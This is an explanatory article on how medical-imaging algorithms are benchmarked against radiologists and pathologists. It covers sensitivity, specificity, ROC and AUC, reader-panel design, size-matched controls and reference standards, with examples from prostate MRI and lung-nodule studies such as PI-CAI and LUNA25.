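# Comparing Algorithms with Human Experts at Reading Images: Time-Limited Panels and Expert Review of False Positives

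## How readers of medical images are scored

In a reader study, several doctors, called readers, interpret the same set of medical images under fixed conditions, and researchers then check how often each reader was right. Most readers are radiologists, who interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans, or pathologists, who examine thin slices of tissue through a microscope or on a screen. Many of these studies now also run a computer algorithm on the same cases. Claims that software reads scans as well as a specialist are usually based on such studies.

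A reader of medical images has to find abnormalities and judge what they are. In prostate MRI, as *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Radiologists for the Initial Diagnosis of Prostate Cancer* (2021) describes it, a radiologist looks for areas that may be cancer, and a biopsy aimed at the suspicious spot later shows whether it is. A pathologist examining a lymph node from a cancer patient has to find out whether tumour cells have spread there and how large the deposits are. A deposit more than 2 mm across is a macrometastasis, one between 0.2 and 2 mm is a micrometastasis, and anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells. The stage of the cancer and the choice of treatment depend on these findings, yet *Weakly supervised artificial intelligence for multi-cancer detection of lymph node metastasis* (2026) describes the work as slow, laborious and prone to misses.

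Besides misses, the volume of images is a reason to want an algorithm. Lung cancer screening creates an enormous number of CT images, as Setio, Traverso and colleagues (2016) note in *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*. In breast screening, European recommendations for women aged 50 to 69 call for two people to read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), with a consensus or an arbiter when they disagree. That takes many radiologists, and *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) describes the field as short of staff. Software might assist the two readers or replace one of them. In either case, a hospital would want to know how well it performs compared with the person whose work it would change, and the obvious test is to give both the same images.

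A doctor decides whether to call the patient back, take a biopsy or leave the finding alone, while an algorithm outputs numbers. Some algorithms give one score for the whole case. The model in *Artificial intelligence-based model for predicting pulmonary arterial hypertension on chest x-ray images* (2024), for example, gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 1, which stands for the probability that the patient has high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Other algorithms give a list of marks, each with a position in the image and its own score. On a lung CT scan, the position is three coordinates, and a higher score means that the spot is more likely to be a nodule, a small growth that might be an early cancer.

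### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

Scoring an algorithm or a human reader requires an answer key. The reference standard is the method a study uses to determine the right answer for each case. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of detection software from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, lists several possible bases for this standard: a biopsy or laboratory test, a later scan, a later examination, the output of another device, or the opinion of reviewing clinicians. These are not equally trustworthy, but we assume for now that the answer key is correct.

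Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases called positive, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases called negative. A false positive is a case, or a mark on an image, that is called positive when the reference standard is negative, whether or not the reference standard is correct. A doctor's decision to recall a patient or not is already a call, but an algorithm's scores become calls only once someone picks a threshold and treats every score at or above it as positive.

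Take ten invented cases, four with the disease and six without:

| Case | Reference standard | Algorithm's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | diseased | 0.92 |
| B | diseased | 0.81 |
| C | healthy | 0.70 |
| D | diseased | 0.64 |
| E | healthy | 0.48 |
| F | diseased | 0.35 |
| G | healthy | 0.35 |
| H | healthy | 0.22 |
| I | healthy | 0.15 |
| J | healthy | 0.06 |

At a threshold of 0.60, cases A to D are positive. They include three of the four diseased cases, so sensitivity is 75%. The fourth, C, is healthy, and the other five healthy cases are negative, so specificity is 83%. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 makes cases A to G positive. These include all four diseased cases but also three of the six healthy ones, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to 50%.

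Each of those pairs is an operating point, the sensitivity and specificity that result from one threshold. The algorithm and its scores are the same at both. A claim of 100% sensitivity means very little without the specificity, because a threshold of zero achieves it on any data.

Which point is better depends on what happens to the patients next. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a review for radiologists, recommends favouring sensitivity when a miss has serious consequences, and specificity when the disease is rare and the follow-up tests are risky. Rarity matters because false alarms can outnumber detected cancers even when specificity stays the same. If the example contained ten copies of every healthy case and the threshold stayed at 0.60, specificity would still be 83%, since 50 of 60 healthy cases would be negative, but the number of false alarms for the three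 detected cancers would rise from one to ten.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the algorithm's performance at every threshold, so nobody has to choose one to study it. Sensitivity is on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) is on the horizontal axis. In the example, no case is positive when the threshold is above 0.92, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold is lowered, the curve rises by a quarter for each diseased case it passes and moves right by a sixth for each healthy one. F and G have the same score, so the curve rises and moves right at the same time there, which makes a sloped segment. The curve ends in the top right corner, where every case is positive.

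The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. This makes the AUC easy to compute by hand. Every diseased case is paired with every healthy case, and each pair scores 1 if the diseased case has the higher rating, 1/2 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average of these scores.

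Four diseased and six healthy cases make 24 pairs. A and B rank above all six healthy cases and score 6 points each. D ranks above all of them except C and scores 5. F ranks below C and E, ties with G and ranks above the other three, so it scores 3½. The total is 20½ out of 24, or about 0.85. Adding up the areas of the strips under the plotted curve gives the same figure.

An AUC of 1 means that every diseased case scores higher than every healthy one, and chance would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all ten would not change it. Two curves can have the same area under them and still cross, with one test better at low false-positive rates and the other better at high ones. A clinic works at one point on the curve, where the test with the larger AUC may be the worse of the two.

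Doctors can have ROC curves as well. A reader who rates every case on a five-step scale, from definitely normal to definitely abnormal, provides four possible cutoffs and therefore four operating points. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a single reader rated CT images of 109 patients with neurological problems, 58 of them normal and 51 abnormal. The reader earned 2,642 points from the 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal case, for an AUC of 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032. Even with more than a hundred patients, one reader's AUC is still uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction, and many of the differences between algorithms and doctors are no bigger than that.

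### Counting lesions instead of cases

An ROC curve evaluates each case as a whole, which is awkward when a case can contain several lesions. If a scan has a nodule in the left lung, an algorithm that scored the scan high because of a blood vessel in the right lung would still get credit. The free-response ROC (FROC) curve addresses this by counting the marks placed on suspected lesions. Its vertical axis is the share of true lesions that are marked, and its horizontal axis is the average number of false-positive marks per image.

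Suppose four scans contain five nodules between them. At a high threshold, an algorithm leaves six marks, four on nodules and two on blood vessels. Its sensitivity is 80%, with 0.5 false positives per scan. At a lower threshold, it leaves ten marks, five on nodules and five elsewhere, which raises its sensitivity to 100% and its false positives to 1.25 per scan. The horizontal axis, false positives per scan, has no fixed upper limit because an algorithm can leave as many wrong marks as its designers allow.

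Researchers also need a rule for how close a mark must be to a lesion to count as a hit. Patients with many lesions affect the score more than patients with one. To correct for this, *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* (2021) weights the lesions so that each patient counts equally.

### A panel against the clock, and a second look at the errors

These measures assume that the doctors' readings are a fair sample of how doctors read images, and that the answer key is right. Researchers have a procedure for addressing each assumption.

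Researchers who want readings that resemble ordinary work can give a panel of doctors the algorithm's test cases and set a time limit for the whole batch or for each image. *Diagnostic assessment of deep learning algorithms for detection of lymph node metastases* (Ehteshami Bejnordi, Veta and colleagues, 2017) describes a panel of this kind in CAMELYON16, a competition on lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. Such a panel tests whether the algorithm does better than doctors working at that speed. Measuring what a doctor could find in the same image without a time limit requires an unhurried reader. The choice of limit can matter a great deal. In the chest X-ray study of lung blood pressure, nine doctors had at most five seconds per image, and anyone who thinks that is too short for the task has reason to discount the comparison.

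The other procedure starts from the algorithm's apparent mistakes. If the algorithm marks a spot on a CT scan where the reference standard has no nodule, the mark is scored as a false positive. But if the reference standard came from radiologists looking at the same scan, they may have overlooked a real nodule. So researchers show these marks to experts, who judge each one afresh, as Setio and colleagues did in LUNA16, a competition on finding lung nodules. This review shows how many of the algorithm's apparent errors were errors in the reference standard. It doesn't by itself measure how the algorithm compares with a doctor, because the experts see only the spots the algorithm marked.

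### Three comparisons that go by the same name

"AI versus radiologists" can refer to three different experiments, and a result from one doesn't carry over to the others.

The simplest comparison is between the algorithm alone and readers alone. PI-CAI, a large international study of prostate MRI, used this design. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* (2025) reports that on 1,000 test examinations the study's best algorithm had an AUC of 0.91, against 0.86 for the radiologists. At the radiologists' specificity of 57.7%, it detected 6.8% more clinically significant cancers. Hospitals can use this kind of comparison to estimate what might happen if software read the scans by itself.

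Few hospitals plan to have an algorithm read images alone. More often a doctor would read with the algorithm's output on the screen, so the experiment for that case compares readers with and without it. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025), 61 readers had an AUC of 0.882 unaided and 0.916 with the help of an algorithm from the PI-CAI consortium, which had 0.947 alone. The help closed only about half the gap between the doctors and the algorithm, presumably because the doctors sometimes overruled it when it was right.

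Other studies of assistance found smaller gains. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), six readers went from 0.86 to 0.87 with a commercial system, a difference well within chance. In *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer* (2026), assistance mostly changed the readers' trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Their mean specificity rose from 59.7% to 67.8% while sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 84.5%, so the average reader missed about eight cancers instead of five. Overall accuracy rose slightly, so one could not tell from accuracy alone that readers were missing more cancers.

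The FDA scores detection software's performance on its own separately from its effect on the people who use it. Makers of the software that its guidance covers have to show that the device improves its users' performance, usually compared with the same kind of reading without the device. Researchers have more often tested the algorithm alone. Of the mammography studies in *Artificial intelligence in mammography* (2024), a systematic review, 18 tested the algorithm as an independent reader, eight tested radiologists with and without it, and five did both. In one of those five, by Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, radiologists' AUC was 0.02 higher with the algorithm than without it, a statistically significant gain. The algorithm's own AUC was also 0.02 higher than the radiologists', but that difference was not statistically significant.

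In the remaining type of experiment, researchers use no panel. They run the algorithm on old scans and compare the result with the report a radiologist wrote at the time for a real patient. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025) did this with 252 patients from six UK sites. The radiologists, supported by a multidisciplinary team, scored 0.95 and the algorithm scored 0.91, which was within the study's 10% margin for non-inferiority.

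The original radiology report can affect the answer key here. The researchers assumed that men with a negative MRI and no biopsy were free of cancer, which was reasonable for the nine in ten who had a low score on a blood-test measure. But if a radiologist missed a cancer and no biopsy followed, the answer key lists that man as healthy, and an algorithm's correct flag counts as a false positive.

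In mammography, how well an algorithm compares with radiologists can depend on whether their readings come from a reader study or from routine screening. The 2025 *ESR Essentials* recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging cite a review of sixteen studies in which algorithms had a pooled AUC of 0.87 against 0.81 for the radiologists in reader studies. The algorithms performed about the same as radiologists' original readings of mammograms from consecutive women in screening programmes. The two results come from different studies, so differences in the cases and software may explain some of the difference between them.

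## Choosing the claim, the cases and the information each side gets

Anyone who wants to claim that an algorithm reads scans as well as doctors has to decide which doctors to compare it with, under what conditions they will work, and how closely the algorithm must match them. These choices determine how many cases the study needs, where the cases should come from, and what the doctors may look at besides the image. They are much easier to settle before anyone reads a scan than afterwards.

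### What the algorithm has to match

Researchers test the claim that an algorithm is better than the average reader by comparing its score with a panel's mean score on the same cases, so the "average reader" depends on who joined the panel. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2024) used a panel of 62 radiologists from 45 centres in 20 countries, with a median of seven years' experience of reading prostate MRI. An algorithm that beats this panel has beaten fairly experienced radiologists, but it might not beat the few specialists to whom other hospitals send their difficult scans. A panel of trainees would have been easier to beat. An algorithm can also beat a panel's mean score and still lose to its best readers.

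A weaker claim is non-inferiority, meaning that the algorithm is not worse than the readers by more than a margin fixed in advance. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, the UK comparison with original radiology reports, used a margin of 10%, so the algorithm passed with an AUC 0.04 below the radiologists'. Saha and colleagues used a margin of 0.05. The UK algorithm would almost certainly have failed that stricter test, because with 252 patients the uncertainty around the 0.04 shortfall extends well past 0.05. But halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of cases a study needs.

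Researchers can plan for both claims. Saha and colleagues planned to test for non-inferiority first, and for superiority only if the algorithm passed. The organisers of LUNA25, a 2025 competition in the same series as LUNA16, hypothesised in their study protocol, *Benchmarking of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists for Lung Cancer Screening in CT*, that the best algorithms would be non-inferior to the average radiologist at judging whether a lung nodule is cancer. They later reported that the winner was superior.

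To support the claim that an algorithm is as good as routine practice, a study needs to compare it with the reports that doctors wrote for real patients. Nobody has to read the images again, so the study can include many more cases. In PI-CAI, the panel read 400 examinations, while the comparison with the original reports covered all 1,000 in the test set. This comparison is realistic, but the researcher has less control over its conditions. The doctor who wrote the original report knew things about the patient that a panel member doesn't, and the report may have influenced the answer key.

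### Cases from other hospitals

An algorithm can do well on scans that resemble its training scans by relying on features that have little to do with disease, such as the make of the scanner or the way a hospital saves its files. The test cases should therefore come from patients whose scans were not used in training, and preferably from other hospitals.

A small prostate study shows how much the second condition matters. In *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images*, Monfared, Gharib and colleagues (2026) trained several models on four-fifths of the 162 MRI images they had collected and tested them on the remaining 33. Their preferred model had an AUC of 0.905 on those 33 images but only 0.494, no better than guessing, on 142 image slices from Prostate158, a public collection assembled by other researchers. Another of their models, which had an AUC of 0.921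 on the held-back images, classified 137 of the 142 outside slices as cancer, although only 66 were. Monfared and colleagues attributed the drop to differences in scanners, imaging protocols, labels and file formats. Testing on a random fifth of one's own data cannot reveal a problem like this, because the held-back images share these features with the rest.

PI-CAI's designers trained their algorithm on 9,207 examinations from Dutch centres and tested it on 1,000 from centres in the Netherlands and Norway. LUNA25's training scans came from a screening trial at 33 centres in the United States, according to *The LUNA25 Challenge*, the record that accompanies the public data. The test scans came from trials in Europe.

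In a competition, a team that can try many versions on the test cases will also eventually find one that does well on them by chance. The rules in LUNA25's *Phases* addressed this by using two hidden sets. During development, each team could submit up to 15 algorithms, which the organisers scored on a hidden tuning set and ranked on a public leaderboard. For the final test, each team could submit one. The organisers ran the teams' software themselves, so no competitor had access to the test images. The radiologists in the reader study agreed not to share their findings with one another or with developers. However, the organisers picked the winner by its score on the final test set, so that score somewhat overstates the winner's performance.

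### Enriching the test set

Cancer is rare among screening findings. RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test on first-round scans from Danish, Italian and Dutch-Belgian lung screening trials. The participants had 7,614 benign nodules and 180 malignant ones, about one cancer in every 43 nodules. A radiologist who read 300 of these at random would see about seven cancers, and missing one would lower their sensitivity by 14 percentage points. To see 100 cancers, they would have to read more than 4,300 nodules.

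Dozens of radiologists won't agree to read enough ordinary cases to include many cancers, so researchers build an enriched set with far more cancers than practice would supply. In the set used for LUNA25's readers, one in three nodules was malignant. Enrichment makes the estimate of sensitivity much more precise for the same amount of reading. However, the share of alarms that prove to be cancer in an enriched set doesn't show what that share would be in a clinic, and readers who expect more cancer may call it more readily.

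The choice of healthy cases matters at least as much as the number of diseased ones. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared licensed software with routine radiology readings in 959 men who had both an MRI and a biopsy, 830 of whom (86.5%) had clinically significant cancer. The radiologists' sensitivity was 96.0% and their specificity was 20.9%, so they correctly cleared about 27 of the 129 men without significant cancer. In PI-CAI, the routine readings had almost the same sensitivity, 96.1%, but a specificity of 69.0%.

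The threefold gap between the groups of radiologists in recognising a harmless prostate is more likely to come from how the men were selected than from a difference in skill. Men whose scans look clean often never have a biopsy, so the men without cancer in the biopsy study would mostly be those whose scans looked worrying, and the radiologists were bound to do badly on them. On the same men, the software had a specificity of 37.2%. Its sensitivity was 91.3%, lower than the radiologists', and the AUCs of the software and the radiologists did not differ significantly. Neither specificity would be useful for predicting false alarms among men who come in for a first scan.

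### What happens when the nodules are the same size

Researchers can also deliberately make the cancer-free cases harder. Large lung nodules are much more often cancer than small ones, so in a screening population a reader can tell malignant nodules from benign ones quite well by size alone. To test whether a reader can do more than measure, researchers pair each cancer with benign nodules of about the same size, called size-matched controls.

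The pairwise definition of the AUC makes the effect easy to see. Suppose three cancers measure 7, 10 and 14 mm, six benign nodules of the kind that screening usually finds measure 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 mm, and the suspicion score is simply the diameter. The 7 mm cancer earns 5 points for outranking five benign nodules, the 10 mm cancer earns 5½ for outranking five and tying with one, and the 14 mm cancer earns 6 for outranking all six. The total is 16½ points from 18 pairs, an AUC of 0.92. If the cancers and the scoring method stay the same but the benign nodules are two of 7 mm, two of 10 mm and two of 14 mm, the 7 mm cancer earns 1 point from its two ties, the 10 mm cancer earns 3 and the 14 mm cancer earns 5. The total falls to 9 out of 18, an AUC of 0.50.

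*Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* (2021) tested an algorithm against clinicians on two sets of nodules from the Danish screening trial. According to RSNA, whose journal published the study, one set contained 59 cancers and 116 randomly selected benign nodules, and the other contained the same 59 cancers and 118 benign nodules matched to the cancers in size. The radiology news site AuntMinnie also reports results for the PanCan model, a formula that estimates cancer risk from the nodule's size and a few other features of the nodule and the patient, such as a spiky outline, emphysema or a family history of lung cancer.

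| Benign nodules in the test set | PanCan model | Thoracic radiologists | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly selected | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Same size as the cancers | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

All three AUCs fell, PanCan's by 0.19, the algorithm's by 0.10 and the radiologists' by 0.08. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI Takes LDCT Further for Lung Cancer Prediction* quotes the researchers' explanation that size remains a strong predictor but the algorithm relies more than PanCan does on how the nodule looks. The radiologists evidently looked at more than size too. In the later test on all three European trials, PanCan and the algorithm were almost level on ordinary screening nodules, at 0.93 and 0.94, but on size-matched nodules PanCan dropped to 0.60 and the algorithm to 0.79.

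Size-matching lowers everyone's AUC, and it can widen or narrow the gap between an algorithm and radiologists, depending on how much each relies on size. In the 2021 study, the algorithm's lead over the radiologists narrowed from 0.06 to 0.04, and neither lead was statistically significant. A study with matched controls measures who is better at telling apart nodules of the same size, which is useful because radiologists have trouble with nodules of middling size. It doesn't measure who would do better on the next thousand people screened, where size alone would settle most of the comparisons.

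### The LUNA25 result

LUNA25 combined all of these choices. Its organisers, Peeters, Obreja and colleagues, gave the competing teams 4,069 first-round scans from the American trial, with 555 malignant and 5,608 benign nodules (*Benchmarking of AI and Radiologists for Indeterminate Lung Nodule Malignancy Risk Estimation*, 2026). The external test set had 156 malignant nodules and 312 benign ones matched for size, from 463 European scans made between 2004 and 2018. Every nodule was between 5 and 15 mm across, a size range doctors call indeterminate because a single scan often can't show whether a nodule is malignant. The radiologists read a random 300 of the 468 nodules, 100 malignant and 200 benign.

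In LUNA25's *Reader Study*, readers gave each nodule a risk score from 0 to 100 and classed it as low, intermediate or high risk. Low risk meant a return to regular screening, intermediate risk meant an early follow-up scan, and high risk meant immediate follow-up, such as a referral to a lung specialist. The algorithms also gave a score from 0 to 100.

The winning algorithm, from a German start-up, had an AUC of 0.78 on the 300 nodules (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.84), compared with an average of 0.70 (0.65 to 0.74) for 65 radiologists. Peeters and colleagues also compared positive and negative calls, counting a nodule as positive if the radiologist had put it in the intermediate or high class. The algorithm correctly classified 12% more malignant nodules when its threshold was set to match the radiologists' specificity, and had 20% fewer false positives when it was set to match their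 sensitivity. The set had 100 cancers and 200 benign nodules, so this means at most 12 extra cancers found or 40 false alarms avoided. *AI estimates cancer risk in difficult lung nodules better than radiologists* (2026), a release from Radboudumc, the Dutch university hospital that ran the competition, adds that the algorithm outscored 62 of the 65 radiologists.

The organisers report that 75 radiologists had finished all 300 cases when the reader study closed on 19 September 2025, but the published comparison includes 65. Neither the paper's abstract nor the hospital's release gives a reason for leaving out the other ten. There can be good reasons to exclude readers, such as missing forms or too little experience, but an exclusion rule made up after seeing the scores would be a problem.

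The ten readers could hardly have changed the conclusion. If all of them had matched the algorithm's AUC of 0.78, the average for the 75 readers would have been 0.71 instead of 0.70. Even if all ten had beaten the algorithm, the algorithm would still have outscored 62 of the 75.

An AUC of 0.78 looks poor beside the AUCs in the 0.90s that developers of nodule software often quote, but the test set explains most of the difference. The organisers first planned to test the algorithms on the whole Danish set of 65 malignant and 818 benign nodules, without matching, as they explained in *Artificial intelligence in chest imaging*, a session at the European Society of Radiology's congress. One of their own algorithms had an AUC of 0.91 on that set, so under that plan the winner would presumably have had an AUC of about 0.9 or more. The radiologists would have read only the Danish nodules between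 5 and 15 mm, so the algorithms' overall score would have come from an easier set than the readers saw. The benchmark described in *Designing UNICORN* (2026), which covers many kinds of medical data, does include 533 Danish nodules of all sizes without enrichment, so its scores won't be comparable with LUNA25's, even though both tests use scans from the same trial.

The radiologists' 0.70 in LUNA25 should be interpreted with the same care. Thoracic radiologists scored 0.82 on the size-matched nodules of the 2021 study, which included nodules of every size. LUNA25 had harder nodules and a panel with varying levels of expertise. Each difference could account for part of the drop, and the two studies don't show how much. The algorithm's lead of 0.08 is good evidence that it gets more than the average radiologist out of the appearance of a nodule that can't be classified by size alone. It is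 unclear how much of that lead would remain on ordinary screening scans, but my guess is that it would shrink.

 Once size can settle most of the comparisons, it settles them for both sides.

### The same cases for both sides

In LUNA25 and PI-CAI, the algorithm and the readers assessed the same cases. If they had assessed different cases, one side might have scored better because its cases were easier.

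Monfared and colleagues, whose prostate model failed on outside data, also ran a reader study. They write in their abstract that radiologists miss about one cancer in three, while the AI misses fewer than one in 20. They tested the AI on the 33 images they had held back, and it found 20 of the 21 cancers. Five radiologists read 22 different cases, eight of them cancers, with a mean sensitivity of 67.5%. In the body of the paper, Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of cases were different, call the comparison descriptive and recommend that future studies use identical cases.

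The comparison is weak even as a description. With only eight cancers, each miss lowers a reader's sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points, and the five readers ranged from 50% to 100%. The AI found 20 of 21 cancers, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 76% to nearly 100%. The radiologists' mean specificity was also higher than the AI's (91.4% versus 83.3%), so some of the gap in sensitivity may come from their greater caution about calling cancer. The one radiologist who found all eight cancers had a specificity of 64.3%.

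On the outside images from Prostate158, the same AI found 33 of 66 positive slices, a sensitivity of 50%. Comparing that figure with the radiologists' 67.5% to claim that doctors outperform the AI would be as worthless as the opposite comparison, and for the same reason.

### What each side may know

In practice, a radiologist may have an earlier scan to compare with the image, a referral letter, a blood test and a colleague to ask. A pathologist who is unsure about a few cells in a lymph node can order an extra stain that makes tumour cells stand out. Reader studies usually exclude much of this, partly because old cases have incomplete records and partly because the researchers want to know what a reader can learn from the image alone.

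The readers in LUNA25 received the CT scan, the patient's age and gender, and the volume and diameter of the nodule. Screening protocols mostly rely on a nodule's size, type and growth, according to RSNA's 2025 release. Size was almost useless here because the organisers had matched for it, and readers couldn't assess growth because the scans came from the first round of screening. This is realistic for a first screening visit, when a radiologist often has no earlier scan. In later rounds a radiologist can see whether the nodule has grown, and a study of single scans can't show how an algorithm would compare with a radiologist who has that information.

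The expert who decides the right answers can have much more information than the radiologists being tested. At the same European congress session, Bennani and colleagues presented a comparison of four radiologists with a company's nodule software on 250 chest CT scans. The software's patient-level AUC was 0.97 and the radiologists' was 0.88. The radiologists had limited clinical information, while the expert had past scans, follow-up scans and the original reports. Some of the radiologists' errors may therefore have been impossible to avoid with the information they had. The software's maker paid for the study.

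In the small prostate study, Monfared and colleagues gave their readers only the T2-weighted series, which mainly shows anatomy. A prostate MRI normally includes several series, among them a diffusion-weighted one, which shows how freely water moves through the tissue. The standard scoring system gives that series the most weight in the outer part of the gland, where most significant cancers arise. The AI also had only the T2-weighted series, so the restriction was even-handed, but the 67.5% is not an estimate of how many cancers radiologists find at work. Researchers can also test the effect of such a restriction directly. *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a companion to PI-CAI, tested whether readers do as well with a shorter set of series as with the full one.

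The information the readers should get depends on the claim. If the claim is that the algorithm extracts more information from an image than they do, both sides should get only the image. If the claim is that a hospital could use the algorithm in place of a doctor, the doctors should have whatever they would have on an ordinary working day, and the algorithm can have it too if its developers know how to use it. Researchers go wrong when they give both sides only the image and then conclude that the algorithm could replace a doctor in a hospital.

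### PI-CAI against a panel and against practice

PI-CAI is unusually informative because Saha and colleagues tested one algorithm against both kinds of opponent. The 62 panel members read 400 of the 1,000 test examinations, scoring each with PI-RADS, the standard five-point scale for suspicion on prostate MRI. On those 400, the algorithm's AUC was 0.91 and the panel's was 0.86. When a score of 3 or more counted as positive, the panel averaged 89.4% sensitivity and 57.7% specificity. Set to the same sensitivity, the algorithm had 50.4% fewer false positives, which would cut the false-positive rate from about 42% to about 21%. It also flagged 20% fewer low-grade cancers, which often need no treatment and which doctors would rather not find.

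The comparison with practice used the original readings of all 1,000 examinations, which radiologists had made with the patient's history and the chance to consult colleagues. Those readings had a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 69.0%. At the same sensitivity, the algorithm's specificity was 68.9%, so it did not have the large lead over these readings that it had over the panel.

Saha and colleagues' abstract is inconsistent about whether the algorithm passed the test for non-inferiority. They write that "non-inferiority was not confirmed", and The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI*, a news report for cancer specialists, repeats this. But an algorithm passes when the whole confidence interval for the difference in specificity lies above the margin. The lower end of the interval in the abstract is −0.04 and the margin was −0.05, so this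 algorithm passed. The p-value, below 0.001, was also under the threshold for significance. Saha and colleagues conclude that the algorithm was "comparable to the standard of care", which fits these numbers.

By the study's own rule, the algorithm was non-inferior to routine practice in specificity at equal sensitivity. It did not show superiority, because its specificity was a tenth of a percentage point lower. In the sentence that The ASCO Post repeated, the researchers most likely wrote "non-inferiority" when they meant superiority, or treated the slightly lower specificity as a failure even though the margin allowed for it.

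The original readings beat the panel's by 6.7 percentage points in sensitivity and 11.3 in specificity. The original radiologists' access to patient history and colleagues probably explains some of the gap, but other differences may have contributed. The panel read 400 of the 1,000 cases that the original radiologists read, and its members were unfamiliar with the hospitals the scans came from. The original reports may also have influenced the answer key, as in the UK study. Saha and colleagues required at least three years of follow-up, which should reveal many missed cancers, but a slow-growing cancer can go undetected for longer.

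The two comparisons support the claim that the algorithm was better than experienced radiologists who had to work from the examination under study conditions, and about level with radiologists doing their normal job. A reader who hears only about the panel would expect a hospital to gain a lot from the software, but the comparison with normal practice suggests a much smaller gain, at least if the software worked alone.

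### Checking that the algorithm uses the image

Sometimes the algorithm has information that the researchers did not mean to give it. This is a particular risk with vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. When asked whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, a model can guess from the wording of the question and from how often the answer to such questions is yes.

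In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight downloadable systems. Five received both the question and the X-ray, two language models received only the question, and a simple image classifier received only the X-ray. One of the language models, MedGemma-27B-text, got 55.3% right, outperforming two of the five models that received both. It got 91.8% on a block of 452 questions in which the finding was always present, but a model that always answered "yes" would get 100% on that block.

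Lotfinia and colleagues then kept each question the same but swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the right answer was the opposite. A model that reads the image should usually change its answer. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medical use, answered yes to every question, whatever the X-ray. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the right answer changed and 13.6% when a different patient's X-ray left the right answer the same, so its changes were almost unrelated to the disease. Four systems did use the image, but they changed only 48% to 60% of their correct answers when the right answer changed.

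Without the X-ray, Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the four models that used the image, still gave 64% of its original correct answers, while Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present. When the researchers showed it a photograph of a cat instead, it mostly replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest."

Two radiologists and the systems answered the same 200 yes-or-no cases, half of which had the answer yes. The radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, and the systems between 50% and 73%. The equal split makes the comparison fair, because a model that always answers yes scores exactly 50%. In the full set of questions, yes and no answers were nearly balanced overall but not within each block, which was enough for a model with no image to outscore two that had one.

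The no-image control is easy to run. Researchers test the model again without the X-ray, and the remaining score shows how well it can do from the wording alone. This does not replace the swap, since a model that refuses to answer without an image may still make little use of one when it has it. Size-matching serves a similar purpose for lung nodules. A formula that relies heavily on diameter looked as good as a deep learning system until researchers matched the nodules by size, which removed diameter as a clue. Scores from the unmatched set alone would not have revealed the difference.

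## Deciding what counts as the right answer

Every score so far depends on an answer key, which can be wrong. How far to trust the key depends mostly on how much it relies on the skill the study is testing. If readers look for cancer on an MRI scan, a pathologist who has examined the tissue won't repeat their mistakes, but another radiologist looking at the same scan will probably overlook some of the same cancers.

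### Tissue and follow-up

Tissue is the evidence that depends least on the readers. Pathologists already read tissue, so for them the nearest equivalent is an extra stain for tumour cells, which CAMELYON16 used on its lymph node samples.

Because a biopsy is invasive, doctors take one only from patients they already suspect of having the disease. Biopsies can also be wrong. *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for a study of prostate MRI at a London hospital trust, describes two sources of error in prostate cancer. The first is that the needle can miss the cancer. In studies it cites, doctors who left out the routine samples from across the whole gland missed about 5% to 16% of significant cancers. The second is that pathologists disagree about the Gleason score, which grades prostate cancer by how abnormal the tissue looks. In a British study, pathologists matched the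 consensus score 78% of the time, and their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54 overall and 0.44 for a score of 7. A cancer that scores 6 counts as insignificant and one that scores 7 counts as significant, so the reference answer is less reliable near that cutoff.

Without a tissue sample, researchers can wait to see whether the patient develops the disease. The PI-RADS Steering Committee's *Requirements for AI Development and Reporting for MRI Prostate Cancer Detection* sets a minimum of two years of follow-up before a scan counts as truly negative. Waiting is slow, and some patients are lost to follow-up. A cancer found two years later also may not have existed on the day of the scan, so Huang and colleagues link a biopsy to a scan only if it took place within three months. They plan to repeat the analysis with limits of six and twelve months.

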